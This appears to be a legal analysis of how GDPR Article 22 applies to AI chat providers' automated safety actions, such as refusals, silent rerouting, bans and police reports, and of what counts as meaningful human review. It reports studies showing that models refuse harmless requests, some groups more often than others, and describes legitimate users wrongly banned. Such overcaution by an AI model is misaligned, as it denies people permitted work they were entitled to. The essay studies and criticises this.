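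An effect can be serious enough even if the person has alternatives. Recital 71 of the GDPR treats refused credit and rejected job applications as typical cases, although a refused borrower can usually apply to another lender and a rejected applicant can look for other vacancies. In the Ghent case, Vandendriessche could still reach people by paying for advertisements, and Meta argued that doing so was his own choice. The court rejected this argument and used the cost of the advertisements to calculate his damages.

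The objection still applies to many users. Someone who occasionally asks a free assistant for recipes will barely notice a move to a competitor. Switching is harder for someone who has built work around one product, since they would have to rewrite software and would lose saved conversations. It may also do little to help a biologist or security researcher, because a competitor may restrict the same subjects. Users also won't switch to avoid a restriction they don't know about.

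### Grading the safety actions

Under the rulings and guidelines, the relevant factors include whether alternatives exist, how long an action lasts, how much of the service it removes, whether it affects someone's livelihood, whether it implies something shameful, and how vulnerable the person is. A provider cannot simply add these up. Five days was enough in Mekić's case because other factors were serious. A warning that stays on an account for years may matter little if nobody sees it and it changes nothing.

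The table grades each action on the assumption that it is a decision about a person and that no human was meaningfully involved. The grades are estimates based on the rulings and guidelines above.

| Safety action | Serious enough? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Rarely | Other people see it |
| One refusal | Rarely | The user urgently needs the answer |
| Rerouting with notice | Rarely | The user's work depends on the stronger model |
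| Silent rerouting | Rarely for one message | It continues for weeks, or the user relies on a worse answer |
| Throttling | Rarely if brief | A professional user misses work |
| Stricter filters on an account | Sometimes | Much of the user's work falls in the affected subject |
| Treating an adult as a minor | Sometimes | The person cannot prove their age and loses the account |
| Suspension | Sometimes | It is long, or interrupts paid work |
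| Ban | Usually, at least for a paid or professional account | The user barely used a free account, though the contract argument remains |
| Report to the police or a child-protection body | Almost always | Little, unless the report cannot identify the person |

Refusals and bans are the easiest to classify. Whether an action between these two has a serious enough effect depends heavily on the individual, and a provider may know very little about why that person needs its service.

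### Hard cases

A ban that interrupts paid work is about as strong a case for significance as a chat assistant is likely to produce. Suppose a provider bans a freelance developer from a coding assistant she pays for, halfway through a client's project. She loses her contract with the provider, which is a legal effect under the guidelines, and she may also lose income. Moving the project to a rival's tool could take days, even if that tool is as good.

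The developer's case is harder if her employer holds the account. The provider then cancels the employer's contract, and a company has no rights of its own under the GDPR, so she would have to rely on the effect on her work. If the provider cut off the whole company because of a colleague's prompts, she could point out that the guidelines recognise harm caused by other people's behaviour. Their example is a card company that reduces a customer's credit limit because of how neighbours with similar shopping habits repay their debts. But the card company is still making a decision about that customer, while the provider may have made one only about her employer.

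One refusal delays a virologist by a few minutes, but fifty may make the assistant useless for her work while colleagues in other fields become faster. The total effect could well be significant, but she can attribute it to a single decision about her only if a flag on her account tightened the filters. She cannot do so if the classifier assessed each request by its text alone, so two researchers can suffer the same loss and have different rights. Rerouting requests to a weaker model reduces the loss by an amount that depends on whether that model can do the work.

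The third person is someone in distress who has been talking to an assistant for an hour when a classifier ends the conversation. The interruption is short, and the person has other sources of help. Under the guidelines, though, an action with little effect on most people can still be significant for a vulnerable adult. The effect probably depends most on what replaces the conversation. A supportive reply that directs the person to a crisis line affects them less than a blank error message does. The provider's good intentions do not reduce the effect, and Article 22 covers protective decisions as well as punitive ones.

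This case also shows the limits of an analysis based on averages. If abruptly ending a conversation is harmless for 99 people and very harmful for one, the low average effect hardly justifies the harm to that person. The provider can anticipate this risk because its classifier was used to detect signs of distress.

For most adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for teenagers, the restricted version is an inconvenience they can soon end by verifying their age. It is more serious for someone who lacks a suitable document or is unwilling to give an outside company a face scan. Under OpenAI's stricter rule in Italy, the effect on such a person eventually resembles a suspension. The initial age estimate could therefore have a significant effect, even though the 60-day grace period is tolerable. A provider could respond that users can prevent the loss, which is true for those who have a practical way to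 prove their age.

Silent rerouting can affect users' choices without their knowledge, even though they still get an answer. Someone who believes the stronger model answered a question about a drug interaction may rely on the answer, when they could have checked elsewhere had they known a weaker model wrote it. This is unlikely to be significant for one casual question. A hidden downgrade that lasts for months and affects all of a professional's work is closer to Vandendriessche's shadowban, although the provider could reasonably demand evidence that the answers were worse.

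The clearest case is a mistaken report to the authorities, such as when an image classifier misidentifies a parent's photograph of a child's rash as abuse material and the provider automatically reports the parent. If the mere possibility of a report contributed to a significant effect in Mekić's case, an actual report should be significant enough. The provider can correct its own records, but the investigator will still know about the allegation. Whether Article 22 applies would then depend mainly on whether a person meaningfully reviewed the image before the report.

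### Do refusals fall unequally?

The guidelines place exclusion and discrimination at the top of their scale, so an action that seems minor for each user could matter more if it consistently falls on one group. Researchers have measured this in several ways, and the distinction between who the user is and whom the prompt mentions is important.

The most direct evidence comes from *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026). The researchers gave two open models 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia and asked for a one-sentence continuation. In some versions, the user stated that he was a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the instruction was in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English, without a stated identity. A control version had neither a stated identity nor either dialect. The models produced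 about 26,600 responses in total.

One of the models, Google's Gemma-3, gave what the authors class as soft refusals in 28.6% of cases when the user said he was Black, 20.0% when he said he was White, and 4.3% in the control. Most of the increase therefore came from stating any identity at all, but the rate was still 8.6 percentage points higher for Black users than for White users. AAVE alone made little difference, with a rate of 5.3%. The dialect instructions were artificial, and people rarely state their race before asking for a sentence about anarchism, so the figures do not show how often real users meet such refusals.

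Haq and Saldías built on work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B withheld information more often from users whose biographies described them as less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States. These models are old, but the groups matter for Article 22 because some people in them may also find it harder to rephrase a question or to appeal.

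Other results suggest that the choice of model is the main factor. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested how assigning social and demographic personas affected mistaken refusals. The model mattered most, followed by the task and then the persona, although race, gender and religion all had some effect. Newer model families generally refused less, except for Gemma. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found almost no refusals by GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3. LLaMA-3.1-8B refused 11% of prompts in both AAVE and standard American English when it saw the two versions together, a format that makes a model less likely to refuse only one. After the researchers trained it to treat the dialects more equally, it refused less overall, but it refused AAVE prompts more often (5.46%) than standard English ones (2.85%).

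The language of a conversation can also affect how often a model refuses unnecessarily. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. Prompts about race or ethnicity accounted for 61.5% of the refusals, and the model refused 17.8% of prompts containing "Black person". Gemini refused none in either language. The paper suggests that GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to particular English words.

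A larger group of studies measures refusals according to the people whom a prompt mentions or shows:

- *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful text without the hate. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5% depending on the model and dataset, and were highest in a dataset with many names of social groups.
- *VISTA* (2026) tested questions about photographs of people. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time for Asian people and 35.4% for Black people, while GPT-4o-mini never exceeded 1.6% for any group.
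- *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher refusal rates for prompts naming transgender people, Jews, Muslims and Mexicans than for those naming men, Christians or Americans.
- *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that words for an identity could trigger refusals of harmless prompts.

These four studies do not directly show that the assistants treat users from those groups worse. A Christian student asking about Islam would get the same refusal as a Muslim student. Refusals may still affect those groups more, because people often ask about their own religion, community or photographs, but none of the studies measures how often.

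In these tests, some models refuse some groups more often than others, but the groups affected vary, and several widely used models refuse so rarely that any gap is small. One extra refusal would probably not significantly affect a user, even if a statistical pattern explains it. The effect could be significant if the assistant regularly refused to help a group with a useful subject.

Small differences can also grow when refusals or classifier hits feed into an account score. Haq and Saldías cite earlier research in which harmful-content detectors flagged text resembling African American English disproportionately often. In a hypothetical example, a classifier wrongly flags 1% of one group's harmless messages and 1.5% of another's, and five flags trigger stricter filters. If each person sends 300 harmless messages and the errors are independent, about 18% of the first group will reach the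 threshold, compared with about 47% of the second. An error rate one and a half times as high therefore makes members of the second group about two and a half times as likely to face the stricter filters.

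## Human involvement, before an action and on appeal

A ban can fall outside Article 22 if a person genuinely decided on it, even if the user loses their livelihood as a result. A provider whose staff genuinely decide each ban therefore does not need any of the three exceptions. Human involvement is also a safeguard that the provider owes the user after an automated decision under the contract or consent exception.

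Human involvement, whether before an action or on appeal, is meaningful if the person assessing the case has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) deals mainly with review before a decision, but the authority considers its advice relevant to review afterwards too.

A review after a decision cannot make up for the lack of a review before it. According to Rechtbank Amsterdam, Twitter's system restricted Mekić's account automatically. A later review lifted the restriction, but no person had decided to impose it.

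Together, the two roles oddly mean that Article 22 may give a right to human review to a user whom a classifier wrongly bans, but gives none to a user whom a moderator bans after an honest but mistaken assessment. Laws elsewhere have a similar structure. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 19 policies that restrict solely automated decisions, and 12 of them explicitly let people ask for human intervention after such a decision.

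### What a reviewer needs

The Dutch authority consulted on its guidance in March 2025 and published the final version on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The consultation text covers the reviewers, the technology they use, the process they follow and how the organisation trains and monitors them. The authority warns against using it as a checklist, because the circumstances of each case matter.

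Reviewers need information that the algorithm did not use, or at least the freedom to look for it. In one of the authority's examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as underperforming for clocking in late, and a reviewer quickly notices that he had a dentist's appointment. In another, a misplaced comma makes an ordinary sum look like fraud. The authority considers that a decision may still be solely automated if reviewers are not free to judge which facts are relevant.

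Suppose a provider's classifier flags a user for developing malware. A reviewer who sees only the flagged message and its score can do little more than repeat the classifier's work. The rest of the conversation might show that the user was analysing the malware for a bank's security team. The reviewer also needs a way to ask the user, since an innocent explanation may not appear in the conversation.

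A reviewer who reads the whole conversation intrudes on the user's privacy, since it may also cover matters such as their marriage or illness. The Dutch authority accepts that data minimisation and the rules on sensitive data can limit what a reviewer should use, and that people may find a request for more information unpleasant. A provider could show reviewers the flagged exchange first and let them open more of the history if the case depends on it.

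Under the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, reviewers should have the training and qualifications to understand a system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, according to Inside Privacy. Subject knowledge also matters when reviewing a chat assistant's decisions, because someone who has spent years moderating insults may be unable to tell a dangerous question about viruses from one in an undergraduate textbook.

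Reviewers who are technically able to cancel a ban may still lack real authority to do so. The Dutch authority imagines a company that assesses insurance claims and tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Those reviewers may have the formal power to overrule the algorithm, but their instructions discourage them from using it. A provider that capped how often its appeals team could reverse decisions would create the same problem.

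The UK guidance is still provisional. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) was still a draft in June, and the ICO does not appear to have issued a final version since. In *Automated decision making* (2026), Burges Salmon expected a statutory code of practice later in the year.

The draft also interprets a different law. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports that, since its 2025 reform, UK law has defined a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The government can further specify what counts as meaningful. Critics believe the new rules are ambiguous and give organisations a reason to add people for show. Still, the words "in the taking of the decision" help because they direct attention to what someone did in the particular case.

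### The Uber and Ola judgments

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs. The case about four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud produced the most useful ruling on what human review must involve.

Uber argued that people had taken the decisions. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that software first looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's findings. The court of first instance had accepted that the human review was genuine.

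The Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Uber also had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. The risk team worked in Krakow, far from the drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), a barristers' chambers with a member who had advised the drivers' lawyer.

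The fourth driver lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, so the court found it plausible enough that a person had really been involved.

The court found that Uber had failed to show that its staff thought about the software's results before approving them. It did not find that they had approved the results without thinking. This standard is easier for the drivers to meet and harder for the company. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that an outsider can hardly ever prove who made a decision. The company has the records, so it makes sense to expect it to produce them.

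In a case like Uber's, a court would want to know more than OpenAI's statement that trained staff are involved before a ban. It would want to know who the staff were, what they saw and how often they disagreed with the system. Uber's response to the ruling is a reason not to generalise too far from it. The company said that the ruling concerned a few UK drivers in very specific circumstances between 2018 and 2020, and maintained that its review was meaningful.

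An interview is also less conclusive than the fourth driver's case might suggest, because a manager can hold one after deciding. But a conversation can bring out facts that no score contains, and it leaves evidence that someone asked. A chat provider could not interview millions of people, but it could send a short written question before a ban that is likely to interrupt someone's work.

The ruling left another gap by limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) criticised this limit in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person takes the final decision. The user would then lose both Article 22's protection and the explanation. He preferred the broader view of the Austrian regulator, which had ordered an explanation in a case without a solely automated decision. The SCHUFA judgment narrowed this gap eight months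 later, because the algorithm's score can now count as the decision.

Other cases have been simpler because nobody was involved. CNIL's *Automated decisions* says the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, and reports a fine of nearly €825 million. An immediate suspension of a chat account would also be solely automated, even if staff later decided on the ban. BDK Advokati reports that the court in the Ghent case also found no meaningful human intervention in Meta's removals and shadowban.

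### Do reviewers correct the machine or follow it?

A reviewer can have all the necessary information and authority and still accept whatever the system suggests. This tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions is called automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good suggestions because they came from a machine. The Dutch authority lists both among the problems designers should consider.

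One of its examples shows why the bias is hard to resist. An interviewer concludes from experience that a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, but an algorithm has rated the applicant nine based on a cover letter. Because the number looks precise, the interviewer may start to doubt a judgement that is hard to put into words. A moderator who thinks a conversation is probably fiction, and then sees a score of 0.97 for violent intent, is in much the same position. Showing reviewers the conversation before the score might help, and the Dutch authority treats the order in which they see information as part of the design.

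Counting how often reviewers disagree with the system can be a misleading test for automation bias. Suppose two reviewers each approve 98 of 100 proposed bans and reject only mistaken ones. If the first reviewer's classifier made two mistakes in those 100 cases, she caught both. If the second reviewer's classifier made 20, he caught two and missed 18, but his disagreement rate is the same as hers. A provider can tell the two reviewers apart only if it knows the right answer in some cases, for instance by adding a few harmless accounts that it has flagged on purpose.

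Organisations' own descriptions of their review are not very reliable either. A government survey quoted in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) found that 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. The ICO infers that few UK businesses take solely automated decisions because many of their systems retain some human involvement. But the ICO's report on recruitment, published the same month, found that many employers described their tools as merely supporting human decisions when there was often no meaningful human involvement. Inside Privacy calls this the report's central point. The recruitment evidence is the better guide here because the ICO drew on its engagement with more than 30 employers and looked beyond how tools were described.

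The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make the people overseeing them aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that a company can meet this requirement and still take solely automated decisions under the GDPR. The AI Act's duty concerns how a company designs and organises oversight, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR depends on how the company reached its decision about a particular person.

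### Do the people who wrote the rules count?

Under the ICO's draft, designing a system does not count as human involvement in its decisions, because design comes before any real decision and so cannot directly influence the result for a particular person. A provider therefore could not show human involvement in an automated ban by pointing out that its staff wrote the policy, labelled the training examples and chose the threshold. If that work counted, almost no decision would be solely automated, since people design every system.

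Mekić's case fits this view. Somebody at Twitter must have decided what its detector should look for, but the Amsterdam district court still applied the rules on automated decisions to the restriction.

The ICO places some systems outside Article 22 even though they run without anyone watching. Its *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?* gives the example of a tool that removes links to known child sexual abuse material. The tool looks for exact matches with a list of web addresses that people have already confirmed lead to such material. In the ICO's view, people made the decision before the system ran, so the decision is not solely automated. A classifier that removes everything above a certain score for violence is different, because the system decides whether each item counts as violent.

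Twitter's detector and the ICO's list both began with a human choice. The people who compiled the list had established what was at each web address, whereas those who told Twitter's system to look for references to child pornography had not seen Mekić's post, and the same words appear in news reports about preventing abuse. A list can therefore replace a human decision only if it records a judgement about the specific item that the system later finds.

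This matters for image matching, which commonly uses hashes, short codes that software calculates from files. With an exact hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, so a match almost certainly means that the file is identical to one on the list. A perceptual hash changes only slightly when someone crops or compresses an image. Software can therefore find altered copies by accepting codes that are close enough, but it may occasionally match an unrelated image. The ICO considers perceptual matching, like classifiers, more likely to be solely automated.

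Anthropic made 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. According to Anthropic, 12,614 (84%) came from hash matching and 2,018 (13%) came from a classifier for abuse material that is not yet in any database. Another 193 concerned matters such as grooming, and the published categories do not account for the remaining 254. The counts do not show how many hash matches were exact, or how many reports a person checked before they were sent.

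No one can have judged the images in the 2,018 classifier reports before the classifier flagged them. Unless someone looked at an image before Anthropic reported it, the decision to report it was solely automated. At 15 minutes each, 2,018 reviews would take about 500 hours, which is less than one full-time employee works in six months. The true figure would be higher because the reviewer would also see innocent images, and the work is distressing. But staffing cost is a poor reason to leave such reports to a classifier.

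The hash matches are harder to classify. If Anthropic only blocked an image that exactly matched a listed one, the ICO's reasoning would cover it. A ban or a report goes further because it concerns the uploader, and the person who listed the image knew nothing about them. The uploader might be a parent who found the image on a child's phone and wanted to know what to do. Nobody has considered that individual, even if the provider's staff chose in advance to report every match whatever the explanation. That policy may still be sensible, and a provider could argue that such cases are rare.

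An EU provider should be careful with the UK exemption. Under the ICO's reasoning, the age limit in the Finnish lending case might not have produced an automated decision, because a person had chosen the limit beforehand.

### Can a language model decide appeals?

Anthropic tells banned users who want to appeal that its Safeguards team "can further investigate" the ban, and that replies are taking longer than normal. It does not say in that explanation whether a person decides every appeal. With several hundred thousand appeals in six months, any provider would be tempted to let a language model do much of the reviewing.

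Article 22(3) requires *human* intervention, so a language model cannot provide that safeguard by itself. If one model flags an account and a second model reviews the flag before a ban, the decision is still solely automated, however careful the second review is.

There is a reasonable case against this rule. A language model can read a year of conversations in the time a moderator needs for one, doesn't get tired, and can explain its reasons in the user's own language. A current model would probably match many of the human strengths the Dutch authority cites, such as noticing a misplaced comma or a dentist's appointment. The authority also acknowledges that people have biases and that algorithms assess some factors more accurately. If accuracy were the only purpose of human review, a good enough model might eventually do it better than a person.

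Human involvement has purposes beyond accuracy. The authority connects human judgement with dignity. A human reviewer can be asked to justify upholding a ban, or can decide that the rule itself has produced an unfair result. A model handling the appeal may also repeat the original mistake, since two Claude models might misread an unusual conversation in the same way. Whether or not the law should change, a provider has to follow it as currently written.

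Under that text, a model can still translate the appeal, find the relevant conversations and draft a summary. The risk is that the summary determines the outcome. If a model recommends a result and the reviewer nearly always agrees after a few seconds, the recommendation plays a determining role, much like SCHUFA's credit score.

A provider could also let the model reverse bans on its own but send any appeal it would reject to a human reviewer with full authority. A user who gets the account back immediately has little reason to ask for human review. This arrangement would shorten the queue without denying anyone that review, although the provider would have to watch for abusers who learn to write appeals that the model accepts.

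### What the appeal figures can tell

Anthropic's bans increased almost eightfold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The figures below for both periods come from Anthropic, and the percentages are calculated from its rounded totals.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
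| Reversals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

In the later period, Anthropic reversed about one ban for every ten appeals (10.6%). This rate covers only users who appealed, and more than 96% of banned users did not, so it doesn't measure the share of all bans that were mistakes. Someone who knows a ban was a mistake probably has more reason to appeal than someone caught running a scam, so mistakes may be more common among appeals than among all bans. But a wrongly banned person who rarely used Claude may leave without appealing.

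These figures do not show how many bans were false positives, and estimates vary widely with the assumptions. If every reversal corrected a real mistake and nobody else was wrongly banned, there were 42,000 false positives, or 0.37% of bans. If people who did not appeal were wrongly banned at the same rate as appeals succeeded, there were about 1.2 million. If their rate was a tenth of that, there were about 158,000, or 1.4% of bans.

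Even the lowest number depends on the reviewers being right. They may have restored some accounts as a second chance, or because an abuser told a convincing story. They may also have rejected appeals from people who had done nothing wrong. Some appeals from June were probably still waiting when the period ended. If Anthropic had decided only 300,000 of the 398,000 appeals, it would have reversed 14% of those it decided.

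The rise from 3.3% to 10.6% could mean that Anthropic's bans became less accurate. It could equally mean that its reviewers became more willing to correct mistakes, or that they reached a backlog from 2025. The share of banned users who appealed hardly changed, which is weak evidence that the banned population did not change completely.

The 42,000 reversals show that someone or something in the appeals process has the authority to restore accounts and has used it. This matters for Article 22 because an appeals process that never reversed a decision would be hard to defend as meaningful. The reversals don't show whether a person made the decisions, or how carefully that person considered the appeals that failed.

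### How many reviewers would it take?

Time is the easiest of the four requirements to quantify. Suppose a careful review takes five minutes before a ban and 15 minutes on appeal, and a reviewer has 800 working hours in six months after holidays, training and breaks. A difficult case could take far longer.

Reviewing all 11.4 million bans in advance would take 950,000 hours, or about 1,190 full-time reviewers. Reviewing the 398,000 appeals would take about 100,000 hours, or roughly 125 reviewers. Human review after a ban takes less time mainly because so few people appeal.

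The calculation can also test a provider's claim that a person checked every ban. If the provider had 11.4 million bans and 120 reviewers, each check could last about 30 seconds on average. That might be enough to recognise another copy of a known spam account, but not to read a long conversation and consider what the user was trying to do. A court could use the number of cases and the number of staff to help judge whether review was symbolic.

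The problem gets worse as the number of bans grows. At five minutes per ban, the 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025 would have needed about 150 reviewers. Six months later, the same standard would have required eight times as many trained reviewers. A provider can expand its classifiers much faster than its review team, so its review may start out genuine and become token without the provider deciding to change its process.

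A provider does not need to give every ban the same attention. If nine out of ten bans concerned mass-produced fake accounts with no real person affected, reviewing the rest would take about 95,000 hours, or the work of some 120 reviewers. But fake accounts are hard to identify reliably, because the system that wrongly bans a customer may also classify their account as fake. The ICO's draft advises organisations to offer the safeguards for automated decisions to everyone unless they can confidently separate the people who are seriously affected from those who are not. For bans, this suggests offering every user human review on appeal and reserving review before the action for paid accounts, long-standing users and reports to the authorities.

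## When automated safety decisions are permitted

A solely automated ban with serious effects can still be lawful under Article 22 if it is necessary for a contract with the user, authorised by law or based on the user's explicit consent.

Suppose a chemist pays for a chat assistant and uses it in her job developing sensors that detect nerve agents. Over two weeks she asks several dozen questions about how such agents break down and what traces they leave. A classifier flags her as probably researching a chemical weapon, and the system permanently bans her before anyone has read the conversation. She is a false positive, but someone with worse intentions might have asked the same questions. Article 22 applies because the ban is a decision about her, no person made it, and it interrupts her paid work.

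The provider needs one of the Article 22 exceptions as well as the lawful basis that the GDPR requires for any use of personal data. A legitimate interest in preventing misuse may well be a sufficient basis for scanning the chemist's messages, but it is not one of the exceptions. A provider can therefore be allowed to run a classifier but not to ban people automatically based on its output.

### Is enforcing the rules necessary for the contract?

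The chemist accepted terms that forbid weapons work, and the provider will argue that it cannot run a service with rules unless it enforces them. A ban could count as necessary for performing the contract even though it ends the contract. Cutting off a customer who has stopped paying is an ordinary part of running a contract, and removing one who breaks the rules could be too.

It is harder to say which rules are part of the contract. In 2019 the European Data Protection Board issued guidelines for online services on the GDPR's general contract basis, which also depends on necessity. Under them, a company can't make processing necessary just by mentioning it in its terms. The Board accepted that reminding a customer about an unpaid bill is part of a normal contract, but thought that monitoring and profiling customers to prevent fraud probably goes beyond what is necessary for the contract.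 In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice required processing on this basis to be "objectively indispensable" to what the contract is meant to give the user.

These standards are hard for the provider to meet. The chemist pays for answers, and the provider could answer her without checking whether she is building a weapon. The checks protect other people. The Board was not persuaded that fraud monitoring is necessary for an online shop's contracts. This weakens one argument the provider might make, that it would not offer such a capable model to the public if it could not exclude dangerous users, because a shop could say the same about fraud.

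The Ghent court was more generous, accepting that automated enforcement was necessary for Meta's contract with Vandendriessche. This is the most helpful ruling for a provider, but the analogy to a chat assistant is imperfect. Facebook's rules govern what users show one another, so enforcing them shapes the service every user receives, whereas a rule against weapons research mainly concerns what the chemist might do away from her computer.

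The contract exception therefore suits some safety actions better than others. It fits a ban for reselling access or flooding the service with traffic, because both can degrade the service other customers pay for. It fits a hidden account flag poorly, because the user could hardly have agreed to a measure that nobody described. It does not fit a report to the police, because the provider does not owe the user such a report.

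Some users have no contract with the provider, such as a developer who works through her employer's account or a customer of an app built on the provider's model. Article 22 refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller", so one could argue that the customer's contract with the app's operator is enough. The provider would still have to show that its own decision was necessary for that contract.

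A provider that can rely on the exception must still give the user a way to contest the decision. Meta failed to give Vandendriessche one.

### Does it matter that a person could have decided?

A member of staff could have read the chemist's conversation before the ban. If that possibility were enough to make the automated decision unnecessary, the contract exception would cover almost nothing, because a person could in principle take nearly any decision. The safeguards for automated decisions under a contract would then have little purpose.

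The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines avoid this result. A company has to consider whether an effective, less intrusive method exists, but the number of cases can make routine human involvement impractical. Their example is an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and uses software to produce a shortlist.

Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in six months make a similar argument plausible for bans in general. The argument is much weaker for the chemist, because suspected chemical weapons cases are presumably a tiny fraction of the total, and a provider could probably have a person review each of them even if it could not do so for every spam account.

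The provider can also argue that it needs to act quickly. If the chemist really were building a weapon, answers she received while waiting for a review could do harm that the review couldn't undo. That is a good reason to stop her immediately, but not to ban her permanently. The system could suspend her account for two days while someone with the right expertise reads the conversation, which would protect the public about as well as a permanent ban.

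Necessity is much easier to show for a short automatic suspension than for a permanent automatic ban. A short suspension is also less likely to have a significant effect on the user. If a human reviewer then genuinely decides to ban the user, that ban needs no exception because the decision is not solely automated.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission tried to settle the point about human decision-makers by proposing a new version of Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The new version would have made two changes, both shown in the marked-up text of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026).

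The first change replaced the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a rule that companies may take them only in the three permitted cases. The second let companies use the contract exception even if someone could have taken the decision by other means.

The first change, by allowing automated decisions "only" in these cases, would still have prohibited them in all others. It would arguably have done so more clearly than the present text, which needed a Court of Justice ruling to establish that users do not have to invoke the prohibition. But people would have lost a right that they can name in a complaint. The second change matters more to the chemist, because it would have stopped her from arguing that the ban was unnecessary simply because a person could have made the decision.

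The amendment was then dropped and later returned in a weaker form. Member states' governments negotiate in the Council, whose rotating presidency drafts the compromises. The first draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) of 20 February, deleted the whole change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the deletion and opposed any reopening because it feared that the Commission's version would make it easier for companies to justify automated decisions by pointing to a contract.

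The presidency reinstated an amendment in April at the request of several governments, according to a Council of the EU note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). This version kept the right not to be subject to automated decisions and left the GDPR's three exceptions unchanged. It moved the point about human decision-makers to recital 38, outside the binding text.

The move to a recital disappointed supporters of the original proposal. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, calls the contract clarification the most useful part of the Commission's change to Article 22. He complains more broadly that the Council moved questions from binding text into recitals and guidance, leaving the answers to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. The May draft he reviewed also gave the European Data Protection Board the task of writing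 guidelines on the criteria for profiling decisions under Article 22.

Barczentewicz has the better argument on the narrow point, because an exception that fails whenever a human could theoretically decide would almost never apply. EDRi's concern is also reasonable, since a company could read the Commission's wording as permission to ignore human review even when it would be cheap and prevent serious mistakes.

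Recital 38 partly addresses that concern. In the Commission's version, a company with several equally effective "automated processing solutions" should use the less intrusive one. In the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), Germany asked to delete "automated" and said that the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, had recommended the same sentence in their joint opinion.

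That one word could decide the chemist's case. If it stays, the provider only has to compare one automated system with another. If it is removed, the provider also has to compare the automatic ban with human review, and should prefer review if it is equally effective and less intrusive. Human review may not always be less intrusive, since a stranger reading two weeks of someone's conversations affects their privacy in a way that a classifier does not. But most people in the chemist's position, facing a permanent ban from a tool they need for work, would probably accept that intrusion.

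None of this is law yet. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Four days later, Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the European Parliament had not adopted a position, so the two could not begin talks. Members of the Parliament had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. In March, EU leaders asked for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026, which looks very unlikely for this one.

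If the October position follows the draft of 22 June on this point, the Council will try to keep the right, the three exceptions and the rule on sensitive data in the talks. Until a new law applies, providers have to follow the current Article 22, except in the UK, which has replaced its own version.

### Does recital 71 authorise safety decisions?

The second exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises. Under Recital 71 of the GDPR, such a law might permit monitoring for fraud and tax evasion, for example, or measures "to ensure the security and reliability of a service". A provider could argue that banning malicious users is such a measure.

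The argument fails because the recital lists these purposes as examples of what a law may *expressly* authorise. The recital is not itself such a law, so the provider still has to find one.

The recital's wording also fits some safety actions better than others. Blocking stolen accounts or stopping an attack on the provider's servers protects the security of the service. The chemist's questions about nerve agents threatened neither the security nor the reliability of the service, which would have kept working normally. The recital refers to the service's own security, so a provider would have to stretch the word to include protecting the public from its product.

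In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice added that an authorising law must contain safeguards and comply with the GDPR's general principles and its rules on lawful bases. The German court seriously doubted that a national provision on credit scoring complied, and the Court of Justice left that question for the German court to decide. A provider that relies on a vaguely worded law therefore risks finding out later that the law was inadequate.

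### Do the AI Act's safety duties authorise bans?

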